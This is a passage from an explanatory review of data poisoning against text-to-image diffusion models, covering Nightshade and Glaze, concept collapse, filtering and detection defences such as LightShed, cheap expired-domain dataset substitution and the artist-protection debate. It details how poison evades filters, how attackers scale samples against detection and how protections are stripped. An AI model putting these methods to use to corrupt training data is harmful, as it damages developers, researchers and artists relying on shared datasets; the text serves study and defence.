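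A diffusion model can learn one false link between a word and its images without much damage to other concepts, but learning hundreds also damages concepts that nobody targeted. When Ding and colleagues poisoned a single concept with 1 percent of the data, only 12 percent of its images matched the prompt, compared with 83 percent for 500 untargeted concepts. When they poisoned 500 concepts with undisguised pictures, the rates were almost equal, at 37 percent for targeted concepts and 34 percent for the others.

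The collapse also seems to require a model that has learned many concepts. Ding and colleagues added 3,000 mislabelled images for each poisoned class to CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. With eight classes poisoned, about a third of the data was mislabelled, but the model still drew the other two correctly 87 percent of the time. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy on untargeted classes fell from 74 percent to 57 percent with 50 poisoned classes and to 19 percent with 100. In that last test, however, every image in the small update was mislabelled.

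*Awakening the Hydra* describes two kinds of conflict. One word may become linked to several incompatible images, and the attention patterns of different words may overlap, so that the model matches parts of the picture to the wrong words. Its method reduces both by tying each false link to a separate rare trigger word and training on clean examples alongside the poison. With 500 false links, 93 percent of images for ordinary prompts were correct, compared with 96 percent for the clean model. With a trigger-based version of Nightshade, about 57 percent were correct in the same benchmark.

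The number of false links therefore doesn't cause a collapse by itself. But this attacker controls the whole training process, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement comes from removing conflict rather than from the other changes to training. A cleaner test would keep the number of mislabelled pairs constant and divide them among 10, 100 or 500 concepts.

Part of the damage may come from training the model on its own output. In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid found that retraining image models on even small amounts of their own output distorts later images, including those for prompts that weren't part of the retraining. The undisguised poison came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same model it was then used to fine-tune, which might help explain why it did more damage than the altered photographs. Retraining on the model's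 own output can't explain the whole collapse, because the altered photographs started as real pictures.

### Which view of the mechanism fits

The spread of damage to other concepts is hard to reconcile with the view that isolated images keep their influence. An isolated image probably affects generation too late to change a picture's subject, and there is no obvious reason it would change the output for "husky" or "Picasso". The poison evidently changes links that many words share.

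The share argument explains why neighbours protect a concept, but a concept's rarity made almost no difference to the collapse. Ding and colleagues poisoned the 500 most frequent nouns in one model and the nouns ranked 1,501 to 2,000 by frequency in another, then tested both models on the same untargeted nouns. The first model produced images that matched the prompt and looked good enough 38 percent of the time, and the second did so 39 percent of the time.

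The agreement view fits best if it accounts for the shared weights. Samples with a common replacement move a word and its neighbours in one direction. Attacks on a few unrelated words hardly interfere with one another, but hundreds of attacks with different replacements pull the same weights in many directions. These changes needn't cancel completely. For equally strong attacks in unrelated directions, the total movement grows with the square root of their number, so 500 attacks would move the weights about 22 times as far as one.

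### Collapse outside small updates

No experiment described here produced a general collapse in a model trained on web-scale data with a realistic amount of poison. The SDXL updates were small, and poison made up between a fifth and a third of the training pairs when 250 concepts were poisoned. For a random sample from the web to contain that much poison, a similar share of all captioned images on the web would have to be poison. A developer who relies on a few narrow sources would be easier to attack.

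The model trained from scratch is a more realistic case, since the poisoned samples for 500 concepts made up only about 5 percent of its training data. The number of poisoned images needed for a dataset of 600 million pairs depends on how the requirement grows with dataset size. If it stays at 5 percent of the dataset, the attack would need 30 million images. If it is 2 percent of the clean data related to each concept, attacking 500 average concepts would need about 10 million. If 100 samples per concept are enough at any scale, it would need 50,000.

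Shan and colleagues released Nightshade as an app and report 250,000 downloads in the first five days. The download count doesn't show how many altered images end up in training data, or whether different people's images for the same word use the same replacement concept.

A developer would probably notice a general collapse before releasing the model. Repairing a collapsed model is slow. When Ding and colleagues trained one on 30,000 clean pairs, its accuracy rose only from 57 to 73 percent, so they recommend going back to a version saved before the attack.

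Damage to one concept and its neighbours is easier to miss because standard scores average over many prompts. These scores can also miss broader problems. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that after safety training, FID and CLIP scores suggested little or no loss, even though models had become much worse at following instructions about the number of objects, their attributes and their relationships.

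## What curation can prevent and what filters can catch

A developer who tries to keep poison out by discarding every image that looks unusual for its caption can also lose legitimate images. Suppose 100 images in a dataset have captions that name a rare musical instrument. Ninety show it alone on a white background, and ten show someone playing it. A filter that removes the most unusual tenth would remove all ten pictures of someone playing it, and the model would learn to draw the instrument only by itself on a white background.

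Losing ten of the 100 images at random would reduce quality about a twentieth as much as losing 90, by the logarithmic relation between frequency and quality that Udandarao and colleagues found. But filters don't choose at random. Shan and colleagues warn that clean outliers help a model with borderline cases, so a developer who discards them along with the poison would probably get a worse model. A rare concept has few other pictures to make up for the loss, and rare concepts are also the easiest to poison.

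### Five defences against Nightshade

Shan and colleagues tested five defences under assumptions that favour the developer, who knows how the attacker makes the poison and has the same model the attacker used. In most tests, they added 300 Nightshade samples for each targeted concept.

The first defence runs a clean model over every image-caption pair and discards those with the highest denoising error, since poison contradicts what a clean model has learned. Alignment filtering uses a model such as CLIP to score how well each caption describes its image, then discards the lowest-scoring pairs. Gradient filtering computes the training update from each pair and flags unusual updates. Recaptioning keeps every image but replaces its caption with one written by BLIP, an image-captioning model. The last defence flags concepts that suddenly become more frequent.

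The table gives the results for the first four. Recall is the share of the poison that a filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are poison. Each filter also flagged 10 percent of the clean data.

| Defence | Kind of poison | Precision | Recall | Drop in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Mislabelled | 91% | 89% | – |
| Alignment | Nightshade | 63% | 47% | under 4% |
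| High loss | Nightshade | 73% | 47% | under 5% |
| Gradient outliers | Nightshade | – | under 32% | – |
| Recaptioning | Nightshade | – | – | under 6% |

Catching 47 percent of the poison hardly helps because 159 of the 300 samples remain, and the attack works with fewer than that. An attacker who expects a filter to catch a share r of the poison can compensate by publishing 1/(1 − r) times as many samples. That is about twice as many at 47 percent recall and about nine times as many at the 89 percent that alignment filtering achieves against mislabelled images. A plain dirty-label attack would then need 4,500 to 9,000 samples instead of 500 to 1,000.

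The precision figures would be much lower in practice, because precision depends on the share of poison in the data. In a dataset of a million pairs with 300 poison samples, a filter with these error rates would flag 141 poison samples and 100,000 clean images, too many to check by hand. Its precision would be 0.14 percent. If the developer already suspected one concept with 2,260 clean images, the filter would flag 226 of those along with the 141 poison samples, which a person could sort in an afternoon.

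### Why the disguise works

An alignment model easily detects a plainly mislabelled picture, but it can miss a Nightshade picture of a dog, which has a cat's features only in the diffusion model. Shan and colleagues think this is because an alignment model learns to match pictures with text and so depends mostly on high-level content, while a diffusion model's image encoder learns to reconstruct pictures and may depend more on fine detail. They suggest that a developer could build an alignment model whose features also respond to the changes Nightshade makes, but leave this to future work.

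Recaptioning fails for the same reason. Given a Nightshade picture of a dog, BLIP often writes a caption about a dog, which restores the poisoned pair. Given an undisguised picture of a cat with the wrong label, it would presumably write "cat", which would make the pair useful for training. However, Ding and colleagues' comparison suggests that undisguised pictures are the stronger poison. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against clean-label poison and hidden backdoors.

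### Watching how often a concept appears

To test frequency monitoring, Shan and colleagues drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B and repeated this ten times. On average, more than 19 percent of concepts differed in frequency by over 30 percent between the two samples. Adding 300 poison samples to the data for the model trained from scratch changed frequency by less than 30 percent for over 91 percent of poisoned concepts. An alarm set at 30 percent would therefore flag about a fifth of clean concepts and fewer than a tenth of poisoned ones.

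A fixed percentage is a crude test, however. If images were independent random draws, the count for a concept with 2,260 pictures would typically vary by about 48, so 300 extra pictures would stand out. Real web counts vary more, because a single shop's catalogue can add hundreds of similar pictures at once. News and fashion also change what people post, which Shan and colleagues consider the main obstacle.

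Monitoring looks more promising for small updates. A random update of 100,000 pairs contains about 160 clean samples for an average target concept, and adding 300 poison samples would nearly triple that number. A developer could review every concept whose count jumps that much.

### Searching for what the poison samples share

An attacker can disguise each sample, but the samples still have to push the model in the same direction. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, built a filter on this idea. One of its six measurements takes the ten images most similar to image i and averages the similarity between their captions and its own:

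S(i) = (1/10) Σⱼ e(cᵢ) · e(cⱼ)

where e(c) is the text vector of caption c, scaled to length 1, and j runs over the ten neighbours. A low value means that similar pictures usually have different captions. Other measurements look for phrases that recur across many examples, or for a phrase whose removal makes a caption fit its neighbours better. The filter ranks all examples by each measurement, looks for examples that rank high in several combinations, and sets the cutoff from the data without knowing how much poison there is.

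Across 19 attacks on models that match or describe images, the filter removed an average of 98.4 percent of the poison and 5.4 percent of the clean data. A plain alignment score caught 36.5 percent of the poison. But removing most of the poison didn't always stop the attack. In tests with ToxicTextCLIP, the filter removed 91 percent of the poison, yet the attack success rate went from 93.1 to 94.0 percent. In a separate control, the success rate was still 79 percent after removing only the detected samples, but fell to 1.55 percent after removing every poison sample. Evidently, a few remaining poison samples can be enough for an attack to work, as they are for Nightshade.

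The filter can also discard rare but useful images. On data without any poison, it removed 5 to 10 percent of each single-source dataset and 20 percent of a more varied mixture of sources. In one attack, it missed the poison at all four tested rates below 5 percent, and Nightshade's 300 samples in a million pairs amount to only 0.03 percent.

Li and colleagues gave some attackers full knowledge of the filter. One attacker optimised the images against it and used four alternative wordings of the target text. The filter then caught only 1 percent of the poison, but the attack's success rate without any filter also fell from 87 to 8 percent. This is what we would expect if poison works through agreement between samples, since making them less alike also weakens their combined effect. But evading the filter can still help an attacker. In another attack, two alternative wordings reduced the share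 of poison the filter caught to 13 percent and raised the success rate after filtering from about 2 to 16 percent.

Li and colleagues didn't test text-to-image models. Their filter uses CLIP features, in which Nightshade samples look like ordinary dog images with ordinary captions, so it would probably miss them. The same measurements might work on features from the diffusion model's own image encoder, where the nearest neighbours of a poisoned dog image should include cat images with cat captions.

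### Detecting the tool's own traces

A detector that can recognise the alteration itself doesn't have to judge whether an image is unusual. Anyone can download Nightshade and Glaze and run them on clean images to make as many pairs of clean and altered images as they need. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used such examples to train a network that detects and removes the alterations.

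Martin and colleagues describe the network as an autoencoder trained to suppress a picture's visible content and output only an estimate of the alteration. The program then computes the Shannon entropy of that estimate, which is zero if the estimate is blank and rises as its values become more varied. If the entropy exceeds about 0.07, the program flags the picture and subtracts the estimate from it to recover something close to the original.

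LightShed detected 99.98 percent of Nightshade images and correctly passed 100 percent of clean ones. At that detection rate, an attacker who wanted 100 poisoned images to get past the filter would have to publish about 500,000. The lack of false positives is just as important, because it lets the dataset keep odd but genuine photographs, which contain no trace of Nightshade. LightShed can't detect images that are only mislabelled, because they aren't altered either, but alignment filtering catches most of those.

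Martin and colleagues investigated why the alterations made by Glaze and Nightshade are so easy to detect. They found that the alterations follow the edges, shading and dominant directions already in a picture, rather than spreading random noise over it. This makes them hard to see but also gives them a regular structure that a network can learn. Applying Glaze on top of Nightshade made the result easier to detect.

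Martin and colleagues report that LightShed detected 93.8 percent of Nightshade alterations, 50 percent of Glaze alterations and all of the combined ones. These figures probably don't describe ordinary use of the tools. The main dataset had only nine base pictures, and no fraction of nine rounds to 93.8 percent. However, 45 out of 48 does, and they also applied each kind of noise to a single clean picture in 48 ways, using six masks at eight strengths. Many of the alterations in that test were therefore weaker than the tools' own output, which may explain why the detection rate is lower than in the original study.

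In the same experiment, LightShed never detected one kind of coarse random noise, which was unlike anything it had trained on. Random noise isn't poison, since it doesn't move a dog's features towards a cat's, but the result suggests that a new tool that alters images differently could go undetected until the detector's developers obtained examples.

### Cleaning pictures instead of discarding them

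General image models can also remove protective alterations without being trained on any particular protection tool. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected pictures to models such as FLUX.1 with a prompt like "Denoise this image". A diffusion model used this way adds some noise to the picture's latent features and then removes it. The added noise masks the small alteration, and the model rebuilds the picture from the visible content that remains.

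One test used 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist, a tool meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model on an artist's work. After a model was fine-tuned on the protected paintings, a classifier ranked Van Gogh among the three most likely styles for only 1.3 percent of the generated images. A specialised method for removing the protection raised this to 48.2 percent, and FLUX.1 raised it to 74.6 percent.

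Pleimling and colleagues also compared their method with LightShed on pictures protected with Mist. The comparison was small, with 15 participants and pictures of cats. In over 85 percent of comparisons, participants preferred images from a model adapted to unprotected pictures over images from a model adapted to pictures that LightShed had cleaned. LightShed's near-perfect results on Nightshade therefore don't carry over to every tool, although Foerster and colleagues report that a single model can recognise several kinds of alteration.

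Pleimling and colleagues built the denoising step into two protection methods so that each could adjust its alterations to withstand it, but only 17 percent of the pictures kept their protection with one method, and the other failed completely. Their eight case studies did not include Nightshade, but it also makes small changes to an otherwise intact picture, so denoising would probably weaken them too. However, running a large image model on hundreds of millions of pictures would be expensive, and stronger denoising also changes details that the developer wants to keep.

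Another option is to make the image encoder less sensitive to small changes. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) searched for the small changes that most distort a picture's reconstruction, then trained Stable Diffusion's encoder to give the changed picture almost the same features as the original. A disguised picture of a dog would then have features close to those of a dog, so the developer wouldn't need to identify it. The training took 5,000 steps on 100,000 pictures, and a penalty kept the features of clean pictures near their old values so that existing diffusion models could still use them. Reconstructions of clean photographs became slightly more accurate by most measures. Lee and colleagues report better resistance to Nightshade, but an attacker could craft samples against the new encoder if its weights were public.

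### How cheaply outsiders can alter a dataset

Public datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of those domains can put different pictures at the old addresses. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that research by Carlini and others showed an attacker could have poisoned 0.01 percent of LAION-400M (40,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (70,000 pictures) in this way for about $60.

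The buyer can't change the captions, which are already in the list. If 0.1 percent of captions mention dogs, 40,000 randomly chosen pairs would include only about 40 that do. But the buyer can choose domains by subject, and a dog breeder's abandoned website might supply far more dog captions.

A developer can prevent this kind of substitution by storing a digital fingerprint of each picture when the list is compiled and rejecting any download that doesn't match. The check would also reject pictures that a website has only resized or recompressed. It doesn't catch poison that was already online when the crawler first visited.

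Attackers can also insert text into training data through public comment sections and forums. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that such text can shift which of two entities a language model favours. In the smallest model, the shift was 3 percentage points when the inserted text made up 0.001 percent of the training data, and 18.6 points at 0.1 percent.

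Text from anti-AI tools has already reached training data. Zhang and colleagues found 564 such documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and one in FineWeb, a dataset for training language models. They also ran code from a poisoning service through a standard curation process. Two-thirds of the samples contained errors or invented facts, yet 93.6 percent passed, close to the 95 percent for real code. The process apparently checks a document's format but not its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues didn't trace poisoned images in the same way.

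### Choosing the clean data

Adding clean data for a concept and its neighbours should make the concept harder to poison, because Shan and colleagues needed more poison samples when there was more related clean data. On average, they needed poison samples equal to 2 percent of the related clean data, so a developer who trains from scratch would need about 50,000 related clean pictures to force an attacker to use 1,000 samples. Developers can decide where to add pictures by counting those in each concept's semantic neighbourhood. For example, "anime", which has few neighbours, would benefit more than "sculpture".

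It is less clear whether the added pictures should be varied. Varied pictures teach the model more about a concept, but their training updates also cancel each other more, which Nightshade is supposed to exploit. Plain, similar pictures of dogs might therefore offer more protection per image but make the model's output less varied. Shan and colleagues varied the amount of clean data but not how much the pictures differed, so their results don't settle this. A mixture of similar and varied pictures might provide both protection and variety.

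Limiting the number of pictures from any one source would make an attack more work. If a developer accepted at most five pictures of a concept from each website, an attacker would need 20 websites to get 100 samples into the dataset. On large platforms, the limit would have to apply to each account, or it would exclude thousands of unrelated artists. A rare craft or regional style may also be documented mainly on one specialist site, so a strict limit would leave even fewer pictures of some sparse concepts. The limit also wouldn't stop many people from poisoning the same concept independently. The idea follows from the attacker's need for many samples, but Shan and colleagues didn't include it among their defences.

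Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical pictures. It would remove poison made of many copies of one image, but repeated images added little to the attack in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*. Each Nightshade sample starts from a different photograph, so ordinary deduplication would keep them all. Deduplication also doesn't fully prevent memorization, since Imagen reproduced pictures that occurred only once in its training data.

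Recaptioning helps against mislabelled pictures and also repairs ordinary bad captions, which make up a sizeable part of web data. But a captioning model may not know the name of a rare object or a little-known artist, and would then replace a correct, specific caption with a vague one. Keeping the original caption alongside the new one would preserve the name, but also any poison in the caption.

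### Updating and testing the model

Larger updates dilute poison only if they contain more clean pictures of the target. An update of a million random pairs would include about 1,600 pictures of an average concept instead of 160. If an attack needs poison samples equal to 2 percent of the clean pictures, the attacker would need only about 30 more. Deliberately adding clean pictures of each important concept would be more efficient. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a single ordinary photograph of a dog undid much of the damage from 20 poison images.

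*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can make the poison more effective. The experiments used small models and mostly harmless traits, such as answering in another language or preferring owls, as well as a backdoor in a classifier of handwritten digits. They didn't involve image generators, but they are a reason to test a model updated on mixed data instead of assuming that dilution has worked.

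Developers can test each concept before release, which doesn't require recognising poison in the data. They generate some pictures for every word before and after an update and look for words whose failure rate has jumped. If the rate rose from 8 percent to 85 percent, as it did for SDXL with 100 Nightshade samples, a set of 20 pictures would include about two failures before the poisoning and about 17 after. Testing all 22,833 words in LAION-Aesthetic this way would take about 460,000 pictures per model, which is little work compared with training. Damage also spreads to related words, so a test that skipped the poisoned word might still reveal the problem.

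Such a test works best for attacks like Nightshade that change what the model generates for an everyday word. It could easily miss a backdoor with an unusual trigger, a change that appears only when two words occur together, or corrupted output for an artist's name that isn't on the list. It also finds the problem only after the developer has paid for the training. Shan and colleagues consider it impractical at this scale to make a trained model forget particular data, so the main remedy is to go back to an older version.

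Records of where each picture came from would make that remedy easier. If "dog" starts to fail after an update, the developer can list the new pictures with captions about dogs, group them by source and date, and retrain without the suspicious groups. The list is also short enough for imprecise filters to be useful.

More detailed records could track a sample's influence as well as its origin. *PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) records how individual training samples change a model's weights over time and flags those with a high risk of being clean-label backdoors. For hundreds of millions of pictures, these records would be very large. Nightshade samples may also be harder to catch this way, because their updates don't stand out individually.

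### Poisoning as protection for artists

Shan and colleagues see Nightshade as a way to protect artists. They point out that artists can ask companies not to train on their work, through an opt-out list or a notice on their website, but companies are free to ignore these requests, and outsiders can't reliably tell whether a company has done so. If unlicensed pictures might damage a model, companies have a reason to respect the requests or pay for licensed data. Because a few samples are enough, the threat remains even if crawlers collect only a fraction of the altered pictures. Companies could also protect their characters this way. Shan and colleagues suggest that Disney could poison "Cinderella" and agree with other companies on a replacement for "mermaid".

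The Nightshade paper adds that the tool could be useful even if developers learned to detect it, because a developer who discards every flagged picture is keeping the artist's work out of training, as the artist asked. This argument fails if the developer can instead remove the alteration and train on the picture, and LightShed makes this possible.

Critics object that the tools may encourage artists to publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says the tools offer "only a false sense of protection". An artist can't replace copies that others have already downloaded, so a picture that is safe today may lose its protection when someone develops a better removal method. In a statement from the University of Cambridge, Foerster said artists need to know they are still at risk and called for better tools.

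Poison can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Damage to the concept "fantasy art" affects painters who have licensed their work or want models to learn from it. University researchers and small companies use the same public datasets as large developers, but are probably the least able to build a detector or retrain a damaged model. The companies that artists most want to deter may be the best equipped to clean the data.

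A single artist also has little power to poison a model. Nightshade needs dozens of samples that all link the same word to the same replacement concept, so a painter with 20 pictures online would have to coordinate with others. Glaze, not Nightshade, is designed to stop someone from fine-tuning a model on those 20 pictures to copy the painter's style.

Blocking crawlers avoids some of these problems because it doesn't alter any pictures. Zhang and colleagues report that more than a million customers of Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. But an artist can't control every site that reposts their work, and a crawler that hides its identity may get through.

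### The tools in late 2026

Glaze and Nightshade are still popular. Together they have been downloaded over 8.8 million times, according to the LightShed project page, and they were the most discussed image-protection tools in the 25 Reddit communities Zhang and colleagues studied. Users there disagreed mainly about whether the tools work. Of 14 posts in pro-AI communities that criticised protection or poisoning tools, six doubted their effectiveness and none objected to their use in principle.

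Developers of protection and removal methods have responded to each other for several years. After researchers removed Glaze's alterations by adding noise and enlarging the pictures, the Glaze team released version 2.1, which it said was more resistant. *GLEAN* (2024) reported promising results in removing that version's alterations. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) notes that people can train removal models on ordinary public pictures without knowing which protection an artist has used.

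The newest protection methods try to anticipate removal. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) trains a network to alter pictures and scores each protected picture after a random cleaning step. In every test with light cleaning, it gave stronger protection than the other methods compared. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) builds part of the protection into an openly available image model, but it still requires altering the picture and lists resistance to cleaning as an open question. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) tries to predict how well a given artwork will be protected, because earlier research found that protection varies greatly from one artist to another. All three concern people who adapt or edit with an existing model, so they don't show that poison for a large base model can survive cleaning.

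Nightshade's usefulness therefore depends on what a developer does with the data before training. Duan and colleagues showed that it still works on Stable Diffusion 3.5 when the poisoned images stay in the training data. But a developer who trains a detector on Nightshade's output can find almost all of the poisoned images. Although Foerster and colleagues share LightShed's code only for research and on request, other developers can download Nightshade and generate examples to train their own detector.
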